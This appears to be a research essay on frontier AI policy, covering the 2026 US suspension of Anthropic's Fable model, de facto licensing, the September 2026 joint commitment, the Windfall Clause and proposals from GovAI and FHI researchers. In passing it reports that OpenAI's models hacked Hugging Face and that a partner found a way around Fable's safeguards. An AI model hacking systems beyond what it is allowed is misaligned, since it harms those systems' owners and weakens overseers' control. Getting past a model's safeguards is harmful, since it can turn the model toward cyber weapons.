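*A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026, Lawfare) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, said a trusted partner of both the government and Anthropic had found a way around Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. The partner was reportedly Amazon. Sacks said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

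Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the method had revealed a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could also find. It said the letter gave no details of the danger. Both accounts come from parties to the dispute, and the government was already fighting Anthropic in court over a separate decision to label the company a risk to military supply chains.

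Commerce let selected American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June. In his letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick reserved the right to change the licence requirements later, according to the Washington Examiner's *US releases Anthropic's Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*. The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and access to Fable returned the next day. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company promised to give officials early access to important new models and their safeguards, assign staff to help with testing, and warn the government about serious ways around the safeguards.

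OpenAI was preparing to launch GPT-5.6 at the time. Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the company first released the model only to vetted partners, at the government's request. The administration cleared a wider launch in July.

In August the White House discussed its voluntary framework with companies including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish the details, according to SiliconANGLE's *White House, AI firms keep safety framework talks private* (2026). Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework excludes open-weight models. The government could therefore delay an American company's hosted model while people kept downloading Chinese open-weight models.

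### Licensing in practice

In October, a Lawfare article called all this a "de facto" licensing system, meaning one that exists in practice without a law establishing it. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, pointed out that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who had seen it. Conner had already made the full argument in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress. No single step amounted to licensing, but the government had just shut down a product made by Anthropic, OpenAI's competitor, which made its requests hard for OpenAI to refuse.

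Lutnick's words support this reading. He wrote that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). The evidence is limited to two companies in one summer, and a developer that ignores the framework breaks no law until Commerce sends it a letter. But "licensing in practice" is a fair description of those two launches, because the government decided when the public could use the models.

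It was a very different kind of licensing from the one in the July 2023 paper:

| | Deployment licence in the July 2023 paper | American practice in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Legislation that defines the models covered | A 2018 export law and a voluntary framework |
| Standards | Developed with academics and civil society, and known in advance | Classified tests and an unpublished framework |
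| Timing | Before wide release | After release for Anthropic, before it for OpenAI |
| Evidence | Risk assessment and outside examination | For Fable, a report from another company |
| Appeal | No procedure set out | Very limited |

**Legal basis.** Under American export rules, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as exporting it to that person's home country. Commerce can also require a licence for a particular export by sending the company a letter, without first making a public rule. It had used such letters to block chip sales to China. Rozenshtein considered the legal framework at least plausible, and noted that this was the first time the government had used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

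Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Users receive answers from Fable but never see the weights or the code, so it is hard to say what Anthropic has exported. One of the rules Commerce cited concerns military intelligence in a few countries, including Russia and China, yet the letter covered nearly all foreigners. The government's best reply is that a rival can train a copy on the model's answers, a process called distillation. However, the export rules don't treat releasing a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it.

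In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to the remote use of American technology. This also counts against the government, because the bill would have been unnecessary if existing law clearly covered such use. A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the letter on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, so the courts may never settle the question.

**Published standards.** Anderljung and colleagues wanted standards that companies would know in advance, but Anthropic couldn't have known what standard Fable had to meet. If Anthropic is right that other public models could do the same things as Fable, the government also applied its standard to only one developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the outcome the worst version of licensing because it was arbitrary and came after release.

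The July 2023 paper set out no procedure for appealing a refusal. The 2018 export law exempts the Commerce Department's decisions from the ordinary rules for suing federal agencies. A company can still argue that the department violated the Constitution or exceeded its powers, but a court is unlikely to examine whether officials judged the danger correctly.

Conner gives an example of the political misuse that Anderljung and colleagues had worried about. Before an election, an administration could secretly name its own party a "trusted partner" with early access to the best models, and deny the other party the same access. Conner would still let a president restrict a model temporarily, but only under a law that required disclosure and gave companies access to the courts. Rozenshtein and Anthropic also wanted Congress to create a proper process. So the people who objected most to the events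 of June were mostly asking for a better licensing law.

### The joint commitment of September 2026

On 29 September 2026 the Trump administration returned to voluntary promises. At the White House, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, which Trump published as an "accord on super intelligence" (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*).

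The companies agreed to monitor what their models can do and whether they behave as intended, and to give their oversight staff enough power to stop models from hacking other systems. They also agreed to independent assessments and to have a board committee review progress. The administration announced no way to enforce the agreement. Trump called it "morally binding" (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

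Five of the six signatories had already made the voluntary commitments of 2023. The new document focuses more on how a company controls its own models, which makes sense after OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face that summer. But it relies on companies to police themselves, as Basu noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (2026). Anderljung and colleagues had thought self-regulation inadequate even for much weaker models.

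Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, welcomed the commitment in many ways as a route to self-regulation but thought it left questions unanswered. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center told NPR that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race between developers would reduce the harm.

Trump still opposed federal legislation. Members of Congress had introduced bills, including a Frontier Act and an AI Kill Switch Act, which Conner considered early attempts at a framework, but Congress could not agree. House Speaker Mike Johnson said technological progress had made the proposals in an earlier House report obsolete.

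### Britain's missing law

In its 2024 election manifesto, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models. The new government repeated the plan that July in the King's Speech, which sets out planned laws. More than two years later, it had not passed such a law, and the AI Security Institute still depended on companies' cooperation.

In *Guardrails for growth*, published on 18 November 2026, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, a cross-party committee of MPs, called for legislation and identified ten gaps in the British system. The government had no legal right to examine models, no power to halt their release, and no rule requiring developers to report incidents or provide evidence of safety before release. Britain also lacked a definition of acceptable risk, independent checks on companies' safety claims, and adequate controls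 on models that companies use internally or release irreversibly. The other two gaps concerned compensation and whistleblowers.

A law that filled all ten gaps would contain most of the 2023 agenda. Requiring developers to provide evidence before release and allowing officials to block a model would come close to a deployment licence. The committee doubted that any single approach would be enough, and suggested combining specific rules with a general duty on developers to prevent harm, rights for the public, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention.

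Jurisdiction is the hardest problem for such a law. The committee acknowledged that American and Chinese companies develop most of the leading models. Britain could stop a company from selling a model to British customers, but it couldn't inspect a training run in Texas or recall weights that a Chinese developer had published. In December 2026 the news site Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham wanted countries to agree on international principles before Britain passed its own AI bill.

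## Oxford proposals that stayed off the agenda

Many governments considered the 2023 agenda, even if they did not adopt it. They paid much less attention to some other ideas from GovAI and FHI, most of which dealt with AI's profits or with relations between countries.

### The Windfall Clause

If one company built AI that could do most human work, it might become richer than any company in history while many people lost their jobs. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Cihon et al., 2020) proposed that AI companies prepare for this by signing a binding promise to give away part of any such windfall. They would sign voluntarily and early, while a windfall still looked unlikely and the promise cost them little. The six authors, including Allan Dafoe and Jade Leung, all wrote it for GovAI. EA Forum's *Windfall Clause* credits the idea to Nick Bostrom.

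The rough threshold for a windfall was annual profits of 1 percent of world output. A shorter paper with the same title, by O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), suggested rates that work like income tax brackets, so each rate applies only to the profits within its bracket. In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion:

| Profits as a share of world output | Rate | Company's profits in this bracket | Amount owed |
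|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% | $268 billion | $0 |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% | $2,412 billion | $24.12 billion |
| 1% to 10% | 20% | $2,320 billion | $464 billion |
| Above 10% | 50% | $0 | $0 |
| Total | | $5,000 billion | $488.12 billion |

The company would give away just under 10 percent of its profits. Even in the top bracket, it would keep half of every extra dollar, so it would still have a reason to earn more.

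O'Keefe and colleagues also estimated that the promise's expected cost to a company on the day it signed was $649 million in 2010 dollars. They assumed a 1 percent chance of earning these profits every year from 2060, and discounted future payments by about 10 percent a year. Gilead Sciences, the largest corporate donor of 2015, gave $447 million in cash that year, or $414 million in 2010 dollars. The estimate is sensitive to small changes in the assumptions, since a discount rate of exactly 10 percent gives roughly $1 billion.

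The low expected cost matters legally because American directors have to act in their company's interests, and courts judge a decision by what directors could foresee when they made it. In 2005 Facebook gave Mark Zuckerberg stock options that later earned him over $5.3 billion before tax. Paying him that much outright would have been absurd for a company then worth about $100 million, but granting the options was reasonable because nobody knew whether they would be worth anything.

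O'Keefe and colleagues accepted that having governments tax the windfall might be better overall, and said the clause could require a company to pay less if its taxes were already very high. But a clause needs the agreement of a few companies rather than a political majority, and it could send money abroad, which most taxes don't do.

Enforcement is a more serious problem. In a 2020 critique, later published as *Jan Leike on the Windfall Clause*, the AI safety researcher Jan Leike imagined a company with $11 trillion in annual profits that could rationally spend up to $10 trillion on lawyers to escape the clause, while the people who drafted it might have $10 million. He doubted that any court case had ever been so unequal. The imbalance was far smaller when McDonald's sued two campaigners for libel in 1990 and allegedly spent several million dollars against their £30,000.

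Leike said his numbers were made up, and $10 trillion is too high. Under the brackets above, and with the same world output, the company would owe about $1.7 trillion, so it would have no reason to spend more than that to avoid paying. One reader also replied that spending more on lawyers eventually stops helping. But a company can restructure itself or move profits long before anyone sues, and owing $1.7 trillion would give it ample reason to do so.

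Even a charity that won in court might not get the money. *England & Wales & Windfalls* warns that English courts would probably award too little in damages, and that other remedies would often be unavailable. The contract could state how to calculate the damages, but *The Windfall Clause has a remedies problem*, written by a law student, points out that a court might strike out such a term as a penalty.

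A company might also move to a country whose courts would not enforce the promise. Redwood Research's *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US* argues that the American government could easily block such a move with export controls. But the government would have to choose to do so, and export controls wouldn't stop a company from recording its profits in a foreign subsidiary.

Investors may prefer companies that haven't signed the Windfall Clause, which would put the more public-spirited developers at a disadvantage. *The Windfall Clause will shift investment to competitive non-signatory firms*, an extract from the 2020 report, calls this a valid concern. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) uses a mathematical model to show that, if nobody has a clear lead in the race, some versions of the clause could in theory make development fully safe and raise every company's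 expected payoff. This is encouraging, but a model of an idealised race is weak evidence about what real investors would do.

Control of the money is also disputed. *A Windfall Clause for CEO could worsen AI race dynamics* criticises a version of the clause that would give the chief executive control of profits that would otherwise go to a broad group of shareholders, including pension funds. O'Keefe and colleagues proposed that a separate body, protected from improper influence, distribute the money, but they left the design of that body to later work.

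*The Intelligence Dividend*, a 2026 forum post by a product manager named Jason, observes that the clause has mostly gone unused. The clause required nothing of governments, so no ministry had to respond. OpenAI helped pay for the 2020 report, but a company that signed alone would have bound itself and not its rivals. The problem also seemed remote in 2023, when officials were worried about the next generation of models.

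### The wealth funds of 2026

The idea of sharing AI's profits returned after AI companies became extremely valuable. In a 13-page policy paper published in April 2026, OpenAI called for direct payments to citizens from AI-driven growth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026). OpenAI also wanted frontier companies to commit explicitly to sharing wealth and giving to charity over the long term, according to Brave New Coin's *OpenAI calls for New Deal scale policy overhaul to prepare America*. These commitments are similar to the Windfall Clause but have no brackets or contract.

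*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, from Bernie Sanders's Senate office, notes that Anthropic has proposed national wealth funds with stakes in AI. In June Senator Sanders introduced a bill for a one-time tax of 50 percent on the largest AI companies' stock. The Next Web's *Bernie Sanders’ AI bill would hand the public half of OpenAI* (2026) reports that this would create a fund of about $7 trillion and pay every American more than $1,000 a year. Paying $1,000 to each of some 340 million people would take $340 billion a year, or about 5 percent of the fund. The bill's prospects were poor. Fortune (2026) had reported in April that neither Trump nor the Republican Congress seemed to want to regulate AI.

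A fund that already owns shares avoids Leike's problem, because it doesn't depend on a company keeping a future promise. It can also pay out before a company earns 1 percent of world output. But it could lose money if today's share prices are too high, and the magazine Prospect questions whether the AI boom is a windfall. These funds would also benefit only the citizens of one country, whereas O'Keefe and colleagues had hoped to help people everywhere.

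### Shared models and joint institutions

*Democratising AI* (2023) lists several reasons to spread AI's profits, including a widening gap between countries that lead in AI and those that lag behind. In July 2023, *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, by Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, examined four possibilities, one of which was for countries to share the technology itself. Five of its 11 authors also co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, which came out the same month.

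| Possible institution | What it would do | Existing model | Main doubts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission on Frontier AI | Establish what experts agree on | The UN's climate panel | Little research to draw on, and political pressure |
| Advanced AI Governance Organization | Set safety standards, help countries apply them and perhaps check compliance | The UN's civil aviation agency | Standards take too long, and countries may not join |
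| Frontier AI Collaborative | Buy or develop advanced AI and give poorer countries access | Gavi, which funds vaccines | Poorer countries may lack the means to use it, and dangerous technology may spread |
| AI Safety Project | Bring leading researchers together to make AI safer | CERN, the European physics laboratory | Companies may refuse access to their models, and lose their own safety researchers to the project |

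The Collaborative would work on problems that companies have little reason to solve, such as models that work badly in some languages or cost too much. Access could also reward countries that accepted safety rules. But Ho and colleagues doubted that the Collaborative was the best way to help poor countries, which might need education and infrastructure first. They did not claim that any of the four institutions was the most promising option.

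Governments adopted something close to the first. At Bletchley they agreed to an inexpensive, non-binding international review of the science, which Yoshua Bengio, one of Ho's co-authors, later led.

The joint laboratory had a potential sponsor in government, Ian Hogarth, whose 2023 essay Ho and colleagues cite among earlier proposals for international collaboration on advanced AI. But the British taskforce he went on to chair was a national body that mostly tested models, and no minister had the authority or budget to set up a laboratory with other countries. Companies would also have had to give foreign researchers access to their most valuable models.

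### Certifying whole countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, August 2023) proposed a way to make international standards effective. An International AI Organization would check whether each country regulated AI properly, and certify the country rather than its companies. Two of the 12 authors, Robert Trager and Lennart Heim, listed GovAI as an affiliation, and two worked for Microsoft.

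Aviation already works somewhat like this. A UN agency audits how well countries oversee air safety, and if a country falls short, the United States can stop that country's airlines from operating in the US. Under the AI scheme, certified countries would refuse products whose supply chains included AI from uncertified countries. They could also refuse to sell advanced chips to those countries. A software company in an uncertified country would therefore lose its foreign customers and possibly its supply of advanced chips, and would have good reason to press its government to comply.

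Sanctions often fail because each government would rather let others bear the cost. Trager and colleagues suggested making trade restrictions on violators a condition of certification, so that every member would have to write them into its own law. The restrictions would then apply automatically unless a government acted to prevent them. But if a member with a very large market left, others might follow.

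Trager and colleagues sketched standards that went well beyond the July paper. Countries would license frontier models, the companies that trained them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Their example threshold for models was 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the July paper's figure and about three times the compute used for GPT-3. They presented this as one approach among several. The scheme left out military AI. National regulators would normally deal with companies themselves, to keep trade secrets from foreign inspectors, but smaller countries could ask the organisation to monitor companies for them.

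Trager and colleagues wanted governments to agree on the proposed organisation's structure within six months of the Bletchley summit, but the summit produced a declaration without binding rules. The timetable was unrealistic, partly because they assumed that leading countries would soon have licensing or something similar at home, and the United States had no such law to extend abroad. They also acknowledged that the great powers had different interests in AI, whereas nuclear powers share an interest in keeping other countries from getting nuclear weapons.

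The import ban is the weakest part of the plan. Companies now use AI in so many products that customs officials would struggle to trace it, and banning all those products could disrupt much of world trade. The proposal for international standards has made more progress. In November 2026 Britain promised to draft some for the G20, but announced no trade penalties for countries that ignored them.

### Secrecy and surveillance

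The researchers' work on publishing AI research was more cautious. The 2018 report on malicious uses of AI suggested assessing risky research before publishing it, and Shevlane and Dafoe later questioned whether openness was always safer. Neither the report nor Shevlane and Dafoe recommended general secrecy.

Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) explained why secrecy would be unreliable. He imagined that the physicist Leo Szilard had found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. Szilard could hardly persuade colleagues to stop publishing without telling them why, and telling them would spread the secret. Somebody else would probably discover it anyway. If 100 laboratories each had a 2 percent chance of publishing such a result, the chance that all of them kept quiet would be 0.98^100, or about 13 percent.

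Bostrom therefore called censorship a stopgap at best. He preferred to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones, for example by discouraging cheaper ways to enrich uranium while improving the detection of disease outbreaks.

Governments also had little legal power to restrict AI papers, and scientists would have resisted. AI companies began keeping more of their methods secret to protect their business, without any law requiring it. Later rules on frontier models focused on preventing the theft of model weights, which burdens academics much less.

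Bostrom used the bomb example in a broader argument that compared invention to drawing balls from an urn, in which a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesised that if technology keeps advancing, people will eventually acquire abilities that make devastation extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. By devastation he meant at least 15 percent of the world's population dying, or world output falling by more than half for over a decade.

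Three conditions make the world vulnerable in this way: states cannot reliably stop individuals from committing serious crimes, no institution can make states cooperate when their security is at stake, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. If one person in a million would do this, that is about 8,000 people worldwide. Threats of punishment would not deter them, so police would have to prevent every attack.

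To show what that might take, Bostrom described a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone would wear a tag with cameras and microphones, AI would analyse the recordings, and officers would step in if something looked suspicious. It would cost $140 per person a year, less than 1 percent of world output.

He did not recommend building it. He left open whether the hypothesis was true, and said he was not weighing all the arguments for and against more surveillance or stronger global government. He warned that such powers could entrench a tyranny. He suggested starting with partial measures, such as vetting staff in certain biology laboratories and tracking dangerous materials.

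Bostrom argued in the paper that the hypothesis was a real reason to strengthen surveillance. He wrote that states might need to build a surveillance system before they knew of a specific threat, because once they knew, they might have only days to act. He considered keeping the system ready but mostly unused.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, on Overcoming Bias, that nobody had produced data showing that small groups were becoming able to do more harm. He also worried that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that extreme scenarios are a poor guide to policy. His demand for data is reasonable, though a new weapon could appear without any trend beforehand. In the forum discussion *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, some sympathetic readers feared that people would remember little besides the image of the panopticon.

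The likely political backlash is enough to explain why no government adopted Bostrom's proposal as AI policy. GovAI's researchers also moved in the opposite direction. They shared his aim of acting before harm occurs, but their work on compute proposed that governments monitor a small number of data centres and leave ordinary people's devices alone.

### What the choice of ideas suggests

Using its existing powers, a single government could carry out most of the ideas that succeeded. Biden could demand reports under a 1950 law, and Britain could hire people to test models without any legislation. Leading companies were also willing to accept reporting and testing, which they were already doing in part.

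The proposals that governments passed over would have required them to give up money, trade or control, usually to prevent something that had not yet happened. Company support was not enough by itself, since Congress did not pass licensing even though OpenAI's chief executive had called for it. Governments did agree to the scientific review, so an idea did not have to be purely national to be adopted.

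The same people often worked on both kinds of proposal. Cullen O'Keefe and Jade Leung wrote the Windfall Clause and were lead authors on the July 2023 paper, and Leung then spent three years in senior British government posts. Trager co-wrote the July paper and the certification plan within two months. If good connections had been enough to set policy, more of these ideas should have reached the agenda. Officials seem to have chosen the proposals that suited their powers and immediate worries.

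The researchers may also have helped decide which of their proposals stayed off the agenda. They could have promoted testing and reporting harder because they expected officials to accept them, and kept profit-sharing for academic papers. Their publications don't show what they pressed for in private meetings.

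## How much credit the Oxford researchers can be given

Credit for a policy can mean several things. A researcher may have thought of the idea first, or made someone else's idea usable by turning it into a definition, a number or a test that officials could copy. An organisation may have supplied the people who carried the idea out. Either may have led a government to do something it would not otherwise have done.

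Dates, texts and job histories are enough to judge originality, usability and people. Judging what difference the researchers made also requires a guess about what would have happened without them. A researcher might recommend a reporting rule in July and a president might order one in October, but the researcher made no difference if the president would have ordered it anyway. Since nobody can rerun 2023 without GovAI and FHI, the best substitute is to ask what else was pushing governments in the same direction, and which details of their policies those other causes can't explain.

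The American political scientist John Kingdon described how such causes combine in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), which drew on years of interviews about health and transport policy in Washington. He thought that problems, policies and politics developed largely separately. A crisis or a striking event draws officials' attention to a problem. Specialists refine proposals for years, often with no particular crisis in mind. Elections, lobbying and the public mood determine what is politically possible. A big change becomes likely when officials are paying attention to a problem, a proposal is ready and the politics are favourable, which is usually true only for a short time. On Kingdon's account, specialists can have a lot of influence on what a government does about a problem even though they have almost none on whether it acts.

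### What else pushed governments to act

The July 2023 paper came out after just over seven months in which AI had hardly left the news:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT |
| 6 December 2022 | EU governments agree a position on the AI Act that covers general-purpose AI |
| 14 March 2023 | OpenAI releases GPT-4 |
| 22 March 2023 | An open letter calls for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than GPT-4 |
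| 19 April 2023 | Jason Matheny of RAND calls for licensing at a Senate hearing |
| 16 May 2023 | Sam Altman of OpenAI calls for licensing at another Senate hearing |
| 24 May 2023 | Rishi Sunak meets the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind |
| 30 May 2023 | Hundreds of researchers and executives sign a one-sentence statement on extinction |
| 6 July 2023 | *Frontier AI Regulation* appears |

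The releases of ChatGPT and GPT-4 explain the timing of the 2023 agenda better than anything the researchers did. GovAI had been making related arguments for years, and Anderljung had worked inside the British Cabinet Office in 2022, but neither had led to special rules for language models. There were also few finished proposals. Muehlhauser (2023), in *12 Tentative Ideas for US AI Policy*, recalled writing about two years earlier that it was difficult to know which policy goals would help. He ran Open Philanthropy's work on AI policy, so few people were better placed to know which proposals existed. He published his list on 17 April because many people had been asking him for such ideas after the recent advances in AI.

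The Future of Life Institute, which had helped to fund GovAI in 2018, organised the open letter. No government ordered a pause. When Senator Mike Rounds asked the three witnesses at the April hearing about the idea, they all called it impractical and militarily unwise, according to Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause*. One of them, Matheny, also said at the hearing that the country needed a licensing regime (Senate Armed Services Committee, *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The letter may have helped him by making licensing look moderate.

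Altman's testimony did more to publicise licensing. Pirate Wires (2023) reported that he wanted licences to depend on a model's capabilities, so that companies like Google and OpenAI would need them and smaller open-source developers would not. When Senator Lindsey Graham suggested an agency that could grant and revoke licences, Altman agreed. *The Time to Regulate AI Is Now* (2023), from the think tank Center for a New American Security, described a remarkable consensus at the hearing among Democrats, Republicans, IBM, OpenAI and the AI critic Gary Marcus. Microsoft and Google soon published overlapping proposals. All of this happened before the July paper, which cited both the hearing and Microsoft's proposals in its discussion of licences.

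On 30 May, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic signed it. In Kingdon's terms, the statement helped to define the problem, but it recommended no policy.

In Britain the company chiefs had unusually direct access to Sunak. Two weeks after they told him they were surprised by how fast AI was developing, his government announced it would host a summit on AI safety. The timing suggests that the meeting mattered, although he was also looking for a subject on which Britain could lead.

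Europe's rules have the clearest independent history. EU governments began discussing general-purpose AI in 2021, before ChatGPT and long before the July paper, and their position of December 2022 applied some of the duties for high-risk systems to it. Anderljung and colleagues explained in a footnote that they avoided the term "general-purpose AI" because the EU was already using it. The case for independence is weaker for the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which negotiators added only at the end of 2023.

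American rivalry with China also had a traceable effect. Biden's executive order told cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained very large models. According to Sastry and colleagues, such checks had already been proposed to close a possible loophole in the October 2022 chip controls. But the witnesses' answer about a pause suggests that the rivalry was also a reason to regulate American companies less.

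*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) attributes the new rules in the United States, China, the EU and Britain to governments' deep concern about national security, especially the fear that AI would help people make cyber-weapons or biological weapons. This plausibly explains why officials acted, but it is less convincing as a rival to the Oxford explanation, because researchers from FHI and GovAI had been warning about these same dangers since 2018.

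Some of the other causes have the same problem. Altman recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on his blog in 2015, so FHI may have influenced Altman, whose testimony influenced Congress. But nobody can measure how much the book affected what he said eight years later. Any credit would also be for Bostrom's general warning, not for GovAI's proposals.

### Who used "frontier AI" first

In October 2023 Jack Stilgoe wrote that OpenAI had coined the term "frontier AI" and that the British government had let industry decide what to discuss at the Bletchley summit. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, formerly of FHI, asked Stilgoe for his source and said that the first proper definition he could find was in the July paper, though he understood that people had used the term earlier.

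The term "frontier AI" was already in use by 2018. Making Science Public's *Frontier AI* (2023) describes a search for it in news and academic databases. In March 2018 *China Daily* reported a minister's plan to train experts on "frontier AI-related science issues", and a month later a computing magazine wrote that China was leading "frontier AI research". The earliest academic articles in the search, from 2019, were by Chinese researchers writing about medicine and finance. All of these sources used "frontier" to mean advanced, with no suggestion of danger.

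AI companies and their critics began using the word "frontier" in its current sense in early 2023. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), published on 8 March, argued that safety researchers needed to study "frontier" AI systems. In April, Muehlhauser, who sat on Anthropic's board, proposed rules for "frontier AI models". Both put the word in quotation marks, as people do with a term their readers may not know. In May, Shevlane and colleagues defined the frontier by a model's abilities and novelty.

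GovAI's own researchers had not yet settled on the term "frontier AI". That spring, Jonas Schuett, a co-author of the July paper, wrote an article called "AGI labs need an internal audit function", which is now titled *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023).

Neither OpenAI nor GovAI coined the term "frontier AI". Anderljung and colleagues contributed a definition based on danger to the public, and the British government almost certainly copied it, though it could have taken the name from the companies' Frontier Model Forum. When the taskforce changed its name in September 2023, officials explained that frontier AI meant models with dangerous capabilities "sufficient to severely threaten public safety and global security". Twenty consecutive words of the officials' definition match GovAI's July blog post about the paper.

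It didn't last long. By the end of October the government was defining frontier AI by comparison with the most advanced models of the day, much as the companies' forum did. American and European officials chose different terms. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* lists the executive order's "dual-use foundation models" and the EU's "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk".

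"Frontier" also had advantages that did not come from GovAI. *What term to use for AI in different policy contexts?*, a guide for people who work on extreme risks, says the word was well received in Washington, where politicians had used it for Kennedy's "New Frontier" and a recent science bill, the Endless Frontier Act. The guide adds that industry had settled on the term, so people who used it might seem sympathetic to industry.

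### Where 10^26 came from

The July text of *Frontier AI Regulation* contains the figure of 10^26 FLOP, so the figure didn't come from the October executive order. The paper uses it twice in Appendix A. It also suggests in a footnote that a regulator could begin with models trained on more compute than any before, and says that 10^26 FLOP would qualify.

In the footnote, they cite Our World in Data, which charts the compute used to train notable models. They cite Epoch AI and CSET for the cost of such a training run. They don't credit anybody with proposing 10^26 as a legal threshold, and they seem to have picked a round number above the compute used for the largest known models.

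Several people had come close to proposing 10^26 FLOP as the point where legal duties should begin. Yonadav Shavit, one of the 24 authors, had calculated in March how many chips inspectors would need to check to catch a training run slightly above that size, but he didn't propose it as a legal threshold. Muehlhauser suggested covering models trained with as much compute as $1 billion could buy. The July paper put the cost of 10^26 FLOP at about $100 million, so his threshold would have been roughly 10^27 FLOP. Jeff Alstott of RAND was circulating a licensing proposal by 19 April, which may have included its own threshold.

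The general idea of a computing threshold is much older. *Concepts in Advanced AI Governance* describes how American export controls in the 1990s applied to computers above a certain speed, at first 195 million theoretical operations per second. Computers improved so fast that officials had to change the threshold six times in a decade. Those rules were based on a machine's speed and the 2023 proposals on the total computation used in training, but the difficulty of keeping the threshold current is the same.

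The July paper is therefore the earliest known public proposal of 10^26 FLOP as a threshold for regulating AI models. It is less clear whether officials took the number from that paper. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024), which calls the number in the order arbitrary, estimates that GPT-4 used 2.2 × 10^25 FLOP. Officials could have arrived at 10^26 on their own by choosing the first power of ten above every existing model.

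Suppose officials who copied the paper would always have chosen 10^26, and officials who had never seen the paper would have chosen that threshold half the time. The match would then only double the odds that the officials copied, raising a 50 percent probability to about 67 percent.

The order's other numbers suggest that it also drew on other sources. It sets a lower threshold for biological models and a figure for computing clusters, neither of which Anderljung and colleagues proposed. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that the order covered only clusters with networking above 100 gigabits per second. RAND is a more likely influence on the cluster rule. In *Alstott Testimony*, Alstott put a requirement for large computing clusters first among his six recommendations to the Senate that September, and RAND staff helped draft the order.

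Heim and Koessler wrote in 2024 that Biden's order used compute thresholds the way they thought thresholds should be used. This shows that they approved of the order, but it is poor evidence that they influenced it, because they published their argument after he had signed it.

### The evidence for each proposal

The grades below rate the evidence that people from FHI and GovAI deserve each kind of credit. A weak grade can mean that they contributed little or that nobody has published the documents that would prove they contributed more.

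| Proposal | Originated it | Made it usable | Supplied people | Changed the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate class | Partial | Strong | Partial | Weak |
| Compute thresholds | Partial | Strong | Weak | Partial |
| Reports to government | Partial | Partial | Weak | Weak |
| Testing before release | Partial | Strong | Strong | Partial |
| State testing body | Weak | Partial | Strong | Partial |
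| Licensing | Weak | Partial | Weak | Weak |

The separate class gets a strong grade for usability because the British taskforce borrowed its definition. GovAI also had staff on loan to the responsible department that year. But the EU was already creating its own class, and the companies had a name for theirs, so governments would probably have singled out the most capable models anyway.

The researchers worked out definitions, costs and loopholes for compute thresholds, and officials could use this work. California and New York also took the 10^26 threshold from Biden's order into their own laws, so whoever chose it affected which companies have legal duties today. Without the July paper there would probably still have been a threshold, perhaps at the same level. Lennart Heim moved to RAND too late to affect the order.

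The case for reporting goes back at least to *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), in which Jess Whittlestone and Jack Clark argued that governments should track things like training data, computing power and progress on standard tests. Whittlestone later became a GovAI affiliate and a lead author of the July paper, but Clark had no post at GovAI.

GovAI also made the case directly to the White House, whose science office, OSTP, asked for advice on AI policy in May 2023. GovAI's *Response to the OSTP Request for Information National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* recommended requiring developers to report training runs above a threshold, which is close to what the order later required, and added that licences might be needed in the future. The White House therefore received the idea from GovAI, but this doesn't prove that anyone there acted on it. CNAS's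 *Response to OSTP “National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence Request for Information* (2023) also focused on frontier systems. The two responses were not entirely independent, because Anderljung and Tim Fist, two of the July paper's authors, both gave CNAS as an affiliation.

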